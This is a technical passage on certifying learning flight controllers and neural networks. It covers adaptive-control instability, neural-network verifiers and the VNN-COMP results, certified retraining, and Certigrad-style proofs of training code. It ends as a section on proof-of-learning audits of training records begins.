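The first mechanism occurs at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), where the extra dynamics delay the response by half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the motion. The second mechanism, parameter drift, can occur at any frequency. The update rule multiplies the error by another signal and sums the result over time. If both signals contain the same sine wave, their product has a constant part, and the sum can grow without limit.

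In the one-variable example, a faulty sensor can cause the drift. Suppose there is no command and the sensor always reads 0.1 too high. The measured error and the measured motion are then the same number, so *k*′ is *g* times the square of that number and is never negative. The controller keeps raising *k*, but this never removes the error. With *a* = 1 and *g* = 1, *k* passes 11 after about nine hours. If the sensor reads 1.0 too high, this takes about five and a half minutes. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability falls with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A high gain does no harm in the one-variable model, but it eventually causes instability in a system with actuator delays.

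The simulations show that a controller with a valid stability proof can still be unstable when the real system breaks one of the proof's assumptions. The paper's broader conclusion, that the existing algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs, has weaker support. Rohrs and colleagues proved that part of the update mechanism can amplify signals without limit, but they describe their argument that this leads to instability as somewhat heuristic and support it with simulations. They also chose a large command in the first run so that the failure would appear within a reasonable time.

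In that first run, the system became violently unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that was stable for a linear approximation. Checking that each fixed value is stable would have missed this failure. To justify the parameter ranges on which Wilkinson and colleagues rely, an applicant would therefore need to analyze the gains as they change.

### Robust adaptive control

The response to such failures became known as robust adaptive control. It changes the update rule so that disturbances and unmodelled dynamics cannot make the parameters drift indefinitely, but the main changes all have drawbacks.

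| Change | Effect on learning | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead band | Stops learning while the error is below a threshold | Leaves small errors, and needs a known limit on disturbances |
| Leakage | Constantly pulls the parameters towards zero or another fixed value | Causes forgetting in quiet flight |
| Projection | Stops each parameter at the edge of a chosen range | Needs a range that contains the ideal value for every failure |
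| Slow adaptation | Keeps *g* small | May be too slow after damage |

Leakage can create a different problem. Suppose the controller for the unstable aircraft has learned the ideal gain of 3, and the designers add a leak of 1 per cent per second. After 110 seconds of perfectly quiet flight, *k* falls to 1, which is too low to keep the aircraft stable. The next gust then causes a burst of motion until the controller relearns the gain.

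Slow adaptation is easier to analyse because the parameters hardly change during one oscillation of the aircraft, so an engineer can study the average effect of the updates. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a stability criterion for this case. The criterion is less useful when a control surface has just jammed, which is when an aircraft may most need fast adaptation.

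Wilkinson and colleagues describe L1 adaptive control, a design method that aims to combine fast learning with guaranteed robustness. The controller can update its estimates as fast as the hardware allows, while a filter prevents the most rapid changes from reaching the control surfaces. The filter also limits how quickly the controller can cancel a real disturbance.

Some of the stronger results rely on projection. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of it in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, which they describe as a long-standing problem. Their proof removes an earlier restriction on the system's starting state. It covers linear systems whose properties do not change over time and whose full state the sensors can measure. An aircraft may fit that description reasonably well before a failure and again afterwards,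 but the failure itself changes the aircraft's properties.

### From one gain to a neural network

In the one-variable example, some value of *k* gives a perfect match. A neural network that approximates an unknown function usually has no perfect setting. Suppose the aircraft follows *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *u*, where *f* is unknown. One can write

*f*(*x*) = *w*\*·*φ*(*x*) + *ε*(*x*)

where *φ*(*x*) contains the outputs of the network's fixed units, *w*\* contains the best possible weights for combining them, and *ε*(*x*) is the approximation error that remains even then. The controller uses its current weights *w* to cancel its estimate of *f*, and updates them by *w*′ = *g·e·φ*(*x*). Repeating the earlier calculation gives

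*V*′ = −*m·e*² + *e·ε*

If *ε* is never larger than 0.2 and *m* = 2, *V* falls whenever the error exceeds 0.1. Below that, *V* can rise, so the weights can drift as they did in the Rohrs simulations. Adding leakage of strength *σ* changes the update to *w*′ = *g*(*e·φ*(*x*) − *σw*), and the calculation becomes

*V*′ ≤ −(*m*/2)*e*² − (*σ*/2)|*w* − *w*\*|² + *ε*²/(2*m*) + (*σ*/2)|*w*\*|²

with *ε* now standing for its largest value. The first two terms pull *V* down when the error or the weights are far off, and the last two are constants. The error and weights must therefore eventually enter a bounded region and stay there. This is ultimate boundedness, a weaker result than an error that goes to zero.

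The size of the region depends on *w*\*, which is unknown. With *m* = 2, *σ* = 0.01 and best weights of total size 10, the formula guarantees that *V* falls once the error exceeds about 0.7. If the total size is 100, that threshold rises to about 7. Jacklin and colleagues likewise criticize Lyapunov analysis for learning systems because the theory alone gives neither the final error bound nor the time needed to reach it. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) states that calculating the largest learning error would require the real, detailed dynamics of the system. An applicant who can justify limits on *f*, *ε* and *w*\* can still calculate a bound, but it may be too large to be useful.

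The limit on *ε* also holds only over a stated range of *x*. The applicant must show separately that the aircraft stays within that range while the controller learns, and severe damage could push the aircraft outside it.

### The analysis of an F-15 network

NASA's F-15 project also tested a controller with a neural network that can grow. In *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, Williams reports on flights in which a dynamic cell structure network supplied the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how forces and moments change with, for example, the aircraft's angle or the position of a control surface. According to Tech Briefs, this type of network adds units based on its accumulated error, which lets it quickly learn increasingly complex relations.

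Yerramalla's doctoral dissertation, *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (2005), applies Lyapunov's method to this type of network and two others. The proofs show that learning converges within a bounded time if the training data come from a fixed source. They cover only the network's learning, whereas the function *V* in the earlier example also covers the aircraft's motion. A network could settle on an accurate description of its data while the controller that uses it was still badly tuned.

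The condition on the data is the greater limitation. An aircraft's data change with speed, altitude and manoeuvre, and a failure changes them abruptly. For such data, Yerramalla developed monitors that check for unstable learning as it happens, and a method that predicts how many learning cycles the network needs to recover from a disturbance of a given size. The dissertation describes stability as a "heuristic measure of correctness". This is reasonable because a network can converge steadily to the wrong values if its sensors are wrong.

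Even a complete proof might not persuade an authority because, as Jacklin observes, most engineers find Lyapunov proofs hard to follow. He suggests also testing the learning algorithm separately, on artificial aircraft models with a known solution. The one-variable aircraft could serve as such a model. If the program is correct and starts from *x* = 0.1 and *k* = 0 with no command, *x* should peak near 1.0 and *k* should stop near 2.0. If *k* stopped at 3.0, the ideal gain, the program would contain an error.

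## Proving properties of a network, and proving them again after each update

The stability proofs for adaptive controllers need equations for the aircraft. Fuel-gauge and camera networks have no such equations, but engineers can still use programs called neural-network verifiers to prove limits on a network's outputs from its weights. Each proof normally applies to one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the network has to prove the property again, reuse part of the old proof, or have shown beforehand that the new weights are safe.

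### What a verifier calculates

The user gives the verifier a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier searches the set for an input whose output violates the condition. It either finds one (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

A network with one input *x* and two units is enough to show the method:

*y* = *w*₁·ReLU(*x*) + *w*₂·ReLU(1 − *x*)

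ReLU is a common activation function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose *x* ranges from 0 to 1, training produced *w*₁ = 1.0 and *w*₂ = 0.9, and *y* must never exceed 1.1.

The method that requires the least computation is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 1.9. The upper bound of 1.9 is above the limit, but there may be no input that produces it, so the result neither proves nor disproves that *y* stays within the limit. The bound is loose because it allows both units to output 1 at the same time, which would require *x* to be both 1 and 0.

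An exact analysis keeps track of that connection. For *x* from 0 to 1, both units pass their inputs on unchanged, so *y* = 1.0*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*) = 0.9 + 0.1*x*. This is at most 1.0, so the property holds. If an update raises *w*₁ to 1.15, the output becomes 0.9 + 0.25*x*, which exceeds the limit for every *x* above 0.8. The input *x* = 1 is then a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

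Exact analysis gets harder when a unit can be either on or off. Suppose the inputs start at −0.2 instead of 0. ReLU(*x*) is now zero for some inputs and *x* for the others, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. With the original weights, *y* is 0.9(1 − *x*) when *x* is negative, so it is at most 1.08. Otherwise, *y* is at most 1.0. The property still holds in both cases. But a network with *n* such units may need 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

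Practical verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose, which is called branch and bound. They can also split the inputs. If the verifier cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal pieces, plain interval bounds are good enough, because the worst piece, from 0.9 to 1, gives 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09.

Tighter bounds reduce the splitting. Several leading verifiers bound each unit with straight lines instead of constants. For *x* from −0.2 to 1, ReLU(*x*) never exceeds the line (*x* + 0.2)/1.2. Adding 0.9(1 − *x*) to this line gives an upper limit of 1.08 without any split.

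A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a yes or no given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) explains that exact methods are typically both sound and complete but often cannot handle large networks, while sound approximations are faster but leave some properties undecided. Soundness matters more for certification because an undecided query only delays approval, whereas a false proof could put a dangerous network into service.

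### From ACAS Xu to the current competition

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The MLEAP project used its tables as a test case. Researchers trained 45 small networks for the task. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: no conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn.

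In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex together with ten properties for these networks. Property 3, for example, gives a range for each of the five inputs and requires that the network never advise "no conflict" when all five are within their ranges. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition's organisers now allow 116 seconds per query.

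VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers now run all the tools, and each team chooses from several types of rented computer that cost the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools on 3,618 queries about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds and splitting, came first, as it had in 2025. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero for an undecided query.

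The benchmarks show which problems tool developers now attempt.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The network never gives certain advice in a stated situation |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The estimate stays in a stated range when the sensor readings do |
| Control of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a stated region |
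| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The answer stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image recognition with VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The answer stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

A benchmark can be included even if the tools cannot settle all its queries. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries change only a single pixel, so the verifier has to explore only a narrow range of inputs. The transformers are much smaller, but every pixel can change. Their designers kept them shallow because transformers are hard to verify, and the two networks correctly classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images.

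An applicant can try to prove rules that cover whole operating situations for a network with a few measured inputs, such as ACAS Xu. The properties usually proved for a network that processes camera images cover slight changes to particular images, which is much weaker evidence about flying in fog or low sun.

### Running the proof again, or reusing it

The most direct approach after retraining is to run every query again. At the competition's time limit, running all 186 ACAS Xu queries one after another would take at most six hours, which is fast enough for monthly updates. But the verifier may fail to settle a query that it settled for the previous version, even if the property still holds. For online learning at the NF-15B's rate, the whole proof would have to finish within 0.0125 seconds.

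Incremental verification saves time by reusing parts of the earlier proof. In the two-unit example, the verifier proved the property by splitting the input range into ten pieces. If an update raises *w*₁ from 1.0 to 1.05, the verifier keeps those pieces and recalculates their bounds with the new weights. The seven pieces below 0.7 still give bounds below 1.1. The other three give bounds as high as 1.14, so the verifier cuts each of them in half, and all six halves pass. The proof for the new version uses 13 pieces, and the verifier did not have to repeat the search that produced the original ten.

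*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this idea to splits on activation functions. A branch-and-bound proof is a tree in which each branch is a case. The incremental verifier starts from a modified copy of the old tree and favours the kinds of split that helped in the old proof. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related method. If the old network had a counterexample, the method first searches the case that contained it. If the old network satisfied the property, it tries to adapt the proof of each case in turn.

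The verifier uses the old proof only as a starting point and checks every case against the new weights, so the result does not depend on the new network behaving like the old one. If the weights have changed a lot, many old cases no longer help, and reusing the proof may not save computation. The gain is most predictable when retraining changes only the last layer. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) includes a separate algorithm for that situation, in which the results for the unchanged layers remain valid.

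### Retraining with the proof attached

Pham and Sun use the old proof to guide the retraining itself. For each proved property, they attach to the network a certificate that gives an interval for every neuron. A third party can check the certificate one layer at a time, confirming that if the values in one layer stay within their intervals, the values in the next layer must too. The third party also confirms that the output intervals imply the property. Checking the certificate takes much less work than finding the proof.

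The retraining works as follows:

1. The developer samples a few inputs from the set that each property covers, labels them with the old network's answers and adds them to the new training data.
2. During training, a penalty discourages values that leave their certified intervals.
3. After each pass through the data, the program checks the certificates and tries to prove any broken property again.
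4. If that fails, the program adjusts the constants that the neurons add to their weighted sums until the certificate holds. It can also widen some intervals, provided they still imply the property.

The program drops any certificate it cannot repair, so the method guarantees that the remaining certificates are valid, but not that every property survives.

Pham and Sun tried it on four kinds of network. They trained the digit network on the digits 0 to 4 and retrained it on 5 to 9. They trained the picture network on five of its ten classes and retrained it on the other five. The properties required both networks to keep giving the same answer when 25 chosen images were changed slightly. The income network had to give the same prediction for two people who differed only in gender.

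| Networks | Properties kept by ordinary retraining | Properties kept with certificates | Accuracy afterwards, without and with certificates | Training time, without and with certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 42 networks | 37 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 89.3% and 89.4% | 77 s and 84 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 46.9% and 74.7% | 72 s and 73 s |
| Small colour pictures | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 37.0% and 33.0% | 446 s and 477 s |
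| Income prediction | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 81.9% and 82.6% | 3 s and 3 s |

The times are for an ordinary six-core computer without a graphics processor. The extra time is small, but the networks are also small, with between 139 and about 4,600 neurons.

The loss of accuracy is clearer when the developer has kept some old data. With a fifth of the original pictures available, ordinary retraining reached 46.8 per cent accuracy on the colour pictures but kept only 4 of the 25 properties. Retraining with certificates kept all 25 and reached 39.8 per cent. For the digits, certificates did not reduce accuracy, which was 93.0 per cent without them and 93.2 per cent with them.

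The added samples alone preserved every property except one, on an ACAS Xu network. The formal repair in step 4 was needed only for that network, whose accuracy dropped from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent. The experiments therefore provide good evidence for adding such samples, but very little evidence of how well the repair would work if an applicant had to rely on it.

A network can keep its proven properties through retraining and still become much less accurate. In a further experiment, Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, then retrained it four times, each time with two new digits. All 25 properties survived, but overall accuracy fell to 34.2 per cent, and the network no longer recognised any 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The certificates remained valid because the properties concerned images of 0 and 1. When the developers kept a fifth of the old data, accuracy after the last round was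 89.5 per cent.

### Proving a whole region of weights safe

These methods check each version after training, but for some properties the developer can prove in advance that certain updates are safe. In the two-unit network with *x* from 0 to 1, the output is *w*₁*x* + *w*₂(1 − *x*), a weighted average of *w*₁ and *w*₂, so it never exceeds the larger one. Any update that keeps both weights at or below 1.1 therefore satisfies the property and needs no new proof.

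A learning system can enforce this with two comparisons. If a gradient step would set *w*₁ to 1.15, the system stores 1.1 instead. This takes almost no time, so it would suit a controller that updates 80 times a second. Designers of adaptive controllers use the same projection to stop parameters drifting, but here the boundary comes from a requirement on the output. An applicant who defines the type design as an update rule with limits could use such a region as the limits.

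For larger networks, it is hard to find a region big enough to be useful. Plain interval bounds prove that the two-unit network with positive weights is safe only when *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at most 1.1. The current weights add up to 1.9, so they fall outside that region.

The 2021 paper on online verification proposes an interval neural network, in which each weight is a range. The earlier proof still applies as long as the actual weights stay within their ranges. Wider ranges allow larger updates but also loosen the bounds on the output, so the developer can widen them only as far as the proof still holds. InterContiNet, a training method from 2022, instead starts with wide ranges that may be unsafe and shrinks them until the network meets an accuracy threshold. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) reports that InterContiNet's ranges are prone to collapse,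 which leaves the network almost unable to learn.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for the largest region they can certify. Their program enlarges a box around the current weights, with a penalty whenever the bounds violate the requirement, and then checks the finished box separately. Calculating the bounds takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. Any training algorithm may then propose an update, and the system moves the proposed weights to the nearest point in the box. The guarantee holds for any new data, even poisoned data.

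The guarantee is statistical because it concerns average accuracy on the old task, which the developer estimates from a sample. Unlike a proof for every input in a stated set, it needs the same allowance for sampling error as an ordinary test result. It also assumes that nobody used the sampled records to choose the box.

The definition of a safe update doesn't require the network to learn the new task, so a system that rejects every update satisfies it. Some of the certified regions were almost that restrictive. In one experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network on two digits and confined its later learning to the region they had certified. The network then reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the next two digits. When they used sample data from those digits to decide which weights to leave free, average accuracy rose to 73 per cent, though it varied widely between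 runs. Without such samples, the best average was about 39 per cent.

Developers can often collect samples for a planned update, such as winter images for a runway detector. For a flight controller that must adapt to an unknown failure, they would have to simulate the failures they can think of, and the region might not let the controller adapt enough to a failure they missed.

The problem is worse in deep networks because interval bounds loosen with each layer. A small range for an early-layer weight can cause a wide range at the output, so the certified region may allow almost no change to the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the final layer in their experiments with a large image network and with language models. For the language models, updates within the region sometimes lowered accuracy on the new task slightly, but the guaranteed accuracy on the original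 task usually remained high enough to be useful.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning. Its certificate allows for states in which several actions are safe, and the policy can then keep learning inside the certified region. Reinforcement learning is closer to flight control than the recognition tasks are, but *SafeAdapt* uses the same interval bounds and so has the same difficulty with deep networks.

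### Formal proofs as certification evidence

In a joint project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance"), EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how an applicant could use formal methods to obtain approval. They published the report in April 2023. EASA states that ForMuLA addresses two of the harder objectives in the concept paper, the stability of the learning algorithm and the stability of the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if a small change in the training data does not produce a very different network, and a trained model is stable if a small change in its input does not produce a very different output.

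Verifiers are well suited to the stability objective for the trained model, because they can directly check that the output changes by no more than a set amount when the inputs change within set limits. Stability of the learning algorithm depends on how the results vary across many possible training runs, so it needs proofs about the training process.

The project's industrial example was a network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last. Collins Aerospace has also supplied three networks for this task to VNN-COMP, and their properties show what an applicant might prove. One kind of property limits how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 sensor values change by 5 to 40 per cent. Another requires the estimate to move in a consistent direction as certain readings change. A third requires the estimate to fall within a given range when the readings lie in given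 ranges. Engineers can write these properties because each input is a physical measurement with a known meaning.

In slides for Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) describes the project's outcome as a proposal to use formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for several key objectives, with EASA's validation. Cofer also says the project positioned the company as a technology leader, so the slides are not a neutral assessment. But EASA's own description of the findings also presents formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. This is encouraging for applicants with networks of the same type, but it does not show that an authority would accept a proof without tests, or that the approach would work for a network that keeps learning in service.

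### Requirements for images

A verifier needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and nobody has written a formula that separates all images containing a runway from all other images. The common substitute is to prove robustness to small pixel changes, starting from images that people have already labelled. If the label is right and the change is too small to matter, the network's answer should stay the same. But a robustness proof for 25 images covers only those images and small changes to them.

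One way to cover more is to verify the camera network together with a second network that generates its images. Kaulen and colleagues describe such a benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces an image, which the camera network uses to steer. A verifier can treat the two networks as one with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and an engineer can write a requirement about every position and heading in a stated range.

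The resulting property is much more meaningful, but it applies only to generated images. If the generator never produces wet tarmac or a shadow across the centre line, the proof does not cover them. The applicant would need data to show that the generated images match the real camera's closely enough. Alternatively, the applicant could limit what the camera network decides and prove properties of a later component that uses measured quantities.

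### Inputs and behaviour outside the proof

Even a perfect specification covers only the inputs it states. In the two-unit network, weights of 1.1 are safe for *x* from 0 to 1. If the sensor drifts and supplies −0.2, the output is 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32, which is above the limit. Proving the property from −0.2 upwards would prevent this, but *w*₂ could then be no higher than about 0.92. Covering a wider set of inputs restricts how far learning can change the weights. The applicant can instead keep the narrow set and add a monitor that rejects inputs outside it.

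Forgetting can also happen where no property applies, as it did with the digits 2 to 7. Tests on old data would have revealed it immediately. An applicant who combines proofs with a test set for the whole operational design domain is much more likely to notice such forgetting, although for online learning those tests would have to run in service.

VNN-COMP also checks networks mostly in isolation. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition for closed-loop systems, in which the network's output changes the state that produces its next input. The closed-loop problem is more important for a flight controller, because a proof that each command stays within limits does not show that a long series of permitted commands will keep the aircraft stable.

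The two approaches can be combined using a Lyapunov function. In the quadrotor benchmark, verifiers must confirm that such a function establishes stability throughout a region around the target. This check is automatic, unlike the hand calculation in the one-variable proof, and it can handle a neural controller. But the benchmark models the quadrotor's motion with another small network, trained to approximate the real equations, so the proof is only as reliable as that approximation. Each proof also covers only one set of controller weights.

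### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the two-unit example, a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits would store 1.1 as about 1.10000002, so a weight held at the edge of the safe region would give an output slightly above 1.1 at *x* = 1. That excess would rarely matter. The verifier's own rounding errors are a greater danger, because they can add up over many layers and lead it to accept a property that is false near the limit.

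The competition changed its rules because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. Suppose a network's highest output is 1.09995 and the limit is 1.1. One tool could prove that the output stays below the limit, while another could submit the input that gives 1.09995 as a counterexample and have it accepted under a tolerance of 0.0001.

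Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with one fixed program. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that cases very close to the limit still depend on how the computer does the calculation.

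Some verifiers avoid false proofs by accounting for rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, offers this for calculations on ordinary processors. An applicant can also leave a margin, for example by holding the weights at 1.09 instead of 1.1. The margin must exceed any rounding error on the aircraft's computer, so the applicant needs to analyse the converted network in the number format it will use in flight.

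Verifiers also have ordinary programming errors. A late bug in one 2026 entry, Agate, made it submit invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the product of an AI coding assistant that two researchers used to build it over two months. To catch false proofs, the competition includes networks for which the organisers already know the correct answers. One set contains only properties with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

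Passing such tests makes a verifier more credible but does not show that its result for a particular aircraft is correct. Certificates like those of Pham and Sun offer stronger protection, because a separate program can check each step of the proof. That program can be much simpler than the verifier, so an applicant could more easily qualify it as a certification tool.

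## Proving that the training was correct

A proof about a finished network is valid regardless of how the network was trained. But it covers only the properties someone specified, and a controller that learns in flight starts using new weights before anyone can check them. Evidence about the training may help with both problems. It has to show that the training software computes the intended algorithm and that the run used the declared data and settings.

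### When training tools need qualification

Under EASA's Objective LM-03, the applicant should document the credit it seeks from the training environment, which includes both hardware and software, and qualify the environment accordingly. An applicant seeks credit when it relies on a tool's output instead of checking it. For example, suppose a training program is designed to keep every weight between −2 and 2. An applicant who cites this limit without looking at the weights is seeking credit. The applicant would not need that credit if it checked every weight in the finished file.

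DO-330 is aviation's standard for qualifying tools. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that the rigour required depends on the tool's intended use and on the safety level, and that each qualification applies to one specific application. The tool's user is fully responsible for the qualification, but the supplier can help by providing a qualification kit, which may include the tool's requirements, user instructions, error messages and test reports.

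For a neural network, the kit would have to cover the whole training process. The second joint report by EASA and Daedalean, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), contrasts training with compilation, which translates source code into a program the computer can run. In training, unlike in compilation, the whole process influences the result, including the data, the programming framework and the specialised hardware. An applicant would therefore have to take responsibility for software that other people wrote and for the processors it runs on.

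Most applicants will probably try to avoid having to prove that the training was correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach under EASA's guidance is to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the static model. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools that approved organisations use. Such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The paper does not discuss training software, but an applicant could make the same argument for it.

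That argument fails when the system learns in service. The training program then runs on the aircraft, so it is airborne software and has to meet DO-178C directly. Nobody checks the new weights before they take effect, so the applicant relies entirely on the program.

### Faults in training code

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) explain why errors in training code are hard to find. An incorrect gradient can stall learning, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. These other causes are so common that developers often blame them and leave the error in place.

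Selsam and colleagues give the example of Theano, a training framework that had been under development for almost a decade when a user reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. After experiments and comparisons with other systems, the developers agreed that Theano probably contained an error. When Selsam and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had found the cause or worked out which other models it affected.

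Some faults do not disrupt training. Suppose a program reads 100 records in batches of 32 and discards the incomplete batch at the end. It uses only 96 records, and unless it shuffles them, it leaves out the same four on every pass. If those four are the only records from nearly empty tanks, a fuel-gauge network never learns that range, even though the auditors checked all 100 records.

A common test for errors in the gradient is to change a weight slightly and measure the change in the loss. With the gauge's single record (signal 2, level 10) and *w* = 3, the program calculates a gradient of −16. The loss is 16.1604 at *w* = 2.99 and 15.8404 at *w* = 3.01. The difference of −0.32, divided by the change of 0.02 in *w*, is also −16, so the program passes the test.

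Such a test checks only the points tried. Selsam and colleagues give the example of a program that should calculate the gradient of log(1 + *e*ˣ), which is *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ), but instead calculates 1/(1 + *e*ˣ). At *x* = 0, both formulas give 0.5, so a test there would pass. At *x* = 2, the program gives 0.12 instead of 0.88.

### What Certigrad proves

Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean, a proof assistant, to rule out such errors for every input. In Lean, a developer can write a program, state a theorem about it and construct the proof, which a small separate program checks. For the faulty function above, the attempted proof ends with the claim that 1/(1 + *e*ˣ) equals *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ). The developer cannot prove this because it is false, and the right-hand side shows what the program should have calculated.

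Certigrad trains models that contain random steps, such as adding noise to a signal. The loss to be reduced is then an average over all the random outcomes. The program cannot try every outcome, so it draws some at random and calculates a gradient from those. The main theorem is that this gradient is unbiased:

average of the sampled gradients = gradient of the average loss

The theorem covers every model that a user can build from Certigrad's components, provided the model meets four conditions:

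- The model is well formed, which means, for example, that no two of its steps have the same identifier.
- The gradients that the calculation needs exist.
- The averages in the theorem exist as mathematical integrals.
- Taking the gradient before averaging gives the same result as taking it afterwards.

A user has to prove that these conditions hold for each model, and Certigrad includes a program that tries to do so automatically. Selsam and colleagues used it for the model in their experiment, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images.

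Work on the proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse, and showed that the first version of the theorem lacked some necessary conditions. The remaining risk is that one of the axioms, the mathematical facts the proof assumes, is false. Selsam and colleagues point out that the harmless-looking axiom *x*/*x* = 1, without an exception for *x* = 0, would let someone prove that 0 = 1, and then any false theorem. An assessor would therefore have to read the axioms and the theorem, but could leave the proof to the checker.

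The theorem leaves out several things that an authority would care about. It applies to exact real numbers, but the computer rounds. The program uses an existing library, Eigen, for matrix operations, so the theorem holds for the running program only if Eigen computes the same functions as the ones in the proof. The main theorem also covers only the gradient, not Adam, the update rule that turned gradients into new weights in the experiment, and it does not guarantee that training will reach a good model.

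The proof adds very little to the program's running time. Selsam and colleagues trained the autoencoder on handwritten digits with Certigrad and with TensorFlow, a widely used framework. The loss fell at the same rate, and each pass through the data took 7 per cent longer with Certigrad. However, they report that the method substantially increased the overall workload during development.

For a controller that learns in flight, an unbiased gradient may not be enough. If the true gradient is −1, samples that alternate between 99 and −101 are unbiased, but a controller that follows them would lurch back and forth. The applicant needs a limit on every update, including the effects of rounding. For the fuel gauge, a suitable theorem would state that the stored *w* always stays between 4.95 and 5.05. Proving this would take much less work than Certigrad did, because the update is only a few lines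 of code.

### Repeating parts of a run

Correct training software can still load the wrong file. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance calls for documenting the whole process, so that the delivered model corresponds precisely to a known training setup and data set. The records include the training curves, which show how the loss changed during the run. But the applicant writes these records, so an authority may want a way to test them.

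Proof-of-learning is a procedure for doing so:

1. Before training, the developer gives the assessor a hash of the data, the program and the settings. A hash is a short value that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints, and notes which records the program used between them.
3. The assessor picks some of the intervals, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

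Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 100 intervals. Repeating five of them takes 5 per cent of the original computation. If the developer used last month's file by mistake, the first check will almost certainly reveal it. If half the intervals are false, five random checks have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if someone tampered with a single interval, the same five checks have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

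Two correct runs may also produce slightly different weights, because computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the partial results in a different order each time.

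Training can enlarge these differences. If every step increases a difference by 1 per cent, it grows 2.7 times over 100 steps but about 21,000 times over 1,000. Short intervals therefore make the comparison easier but require more storage. The developer can often force a fixed order of calculation, but this is slower. Otherwise the assessor has to accept a result that is close but not identical.

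### How a false record can pass

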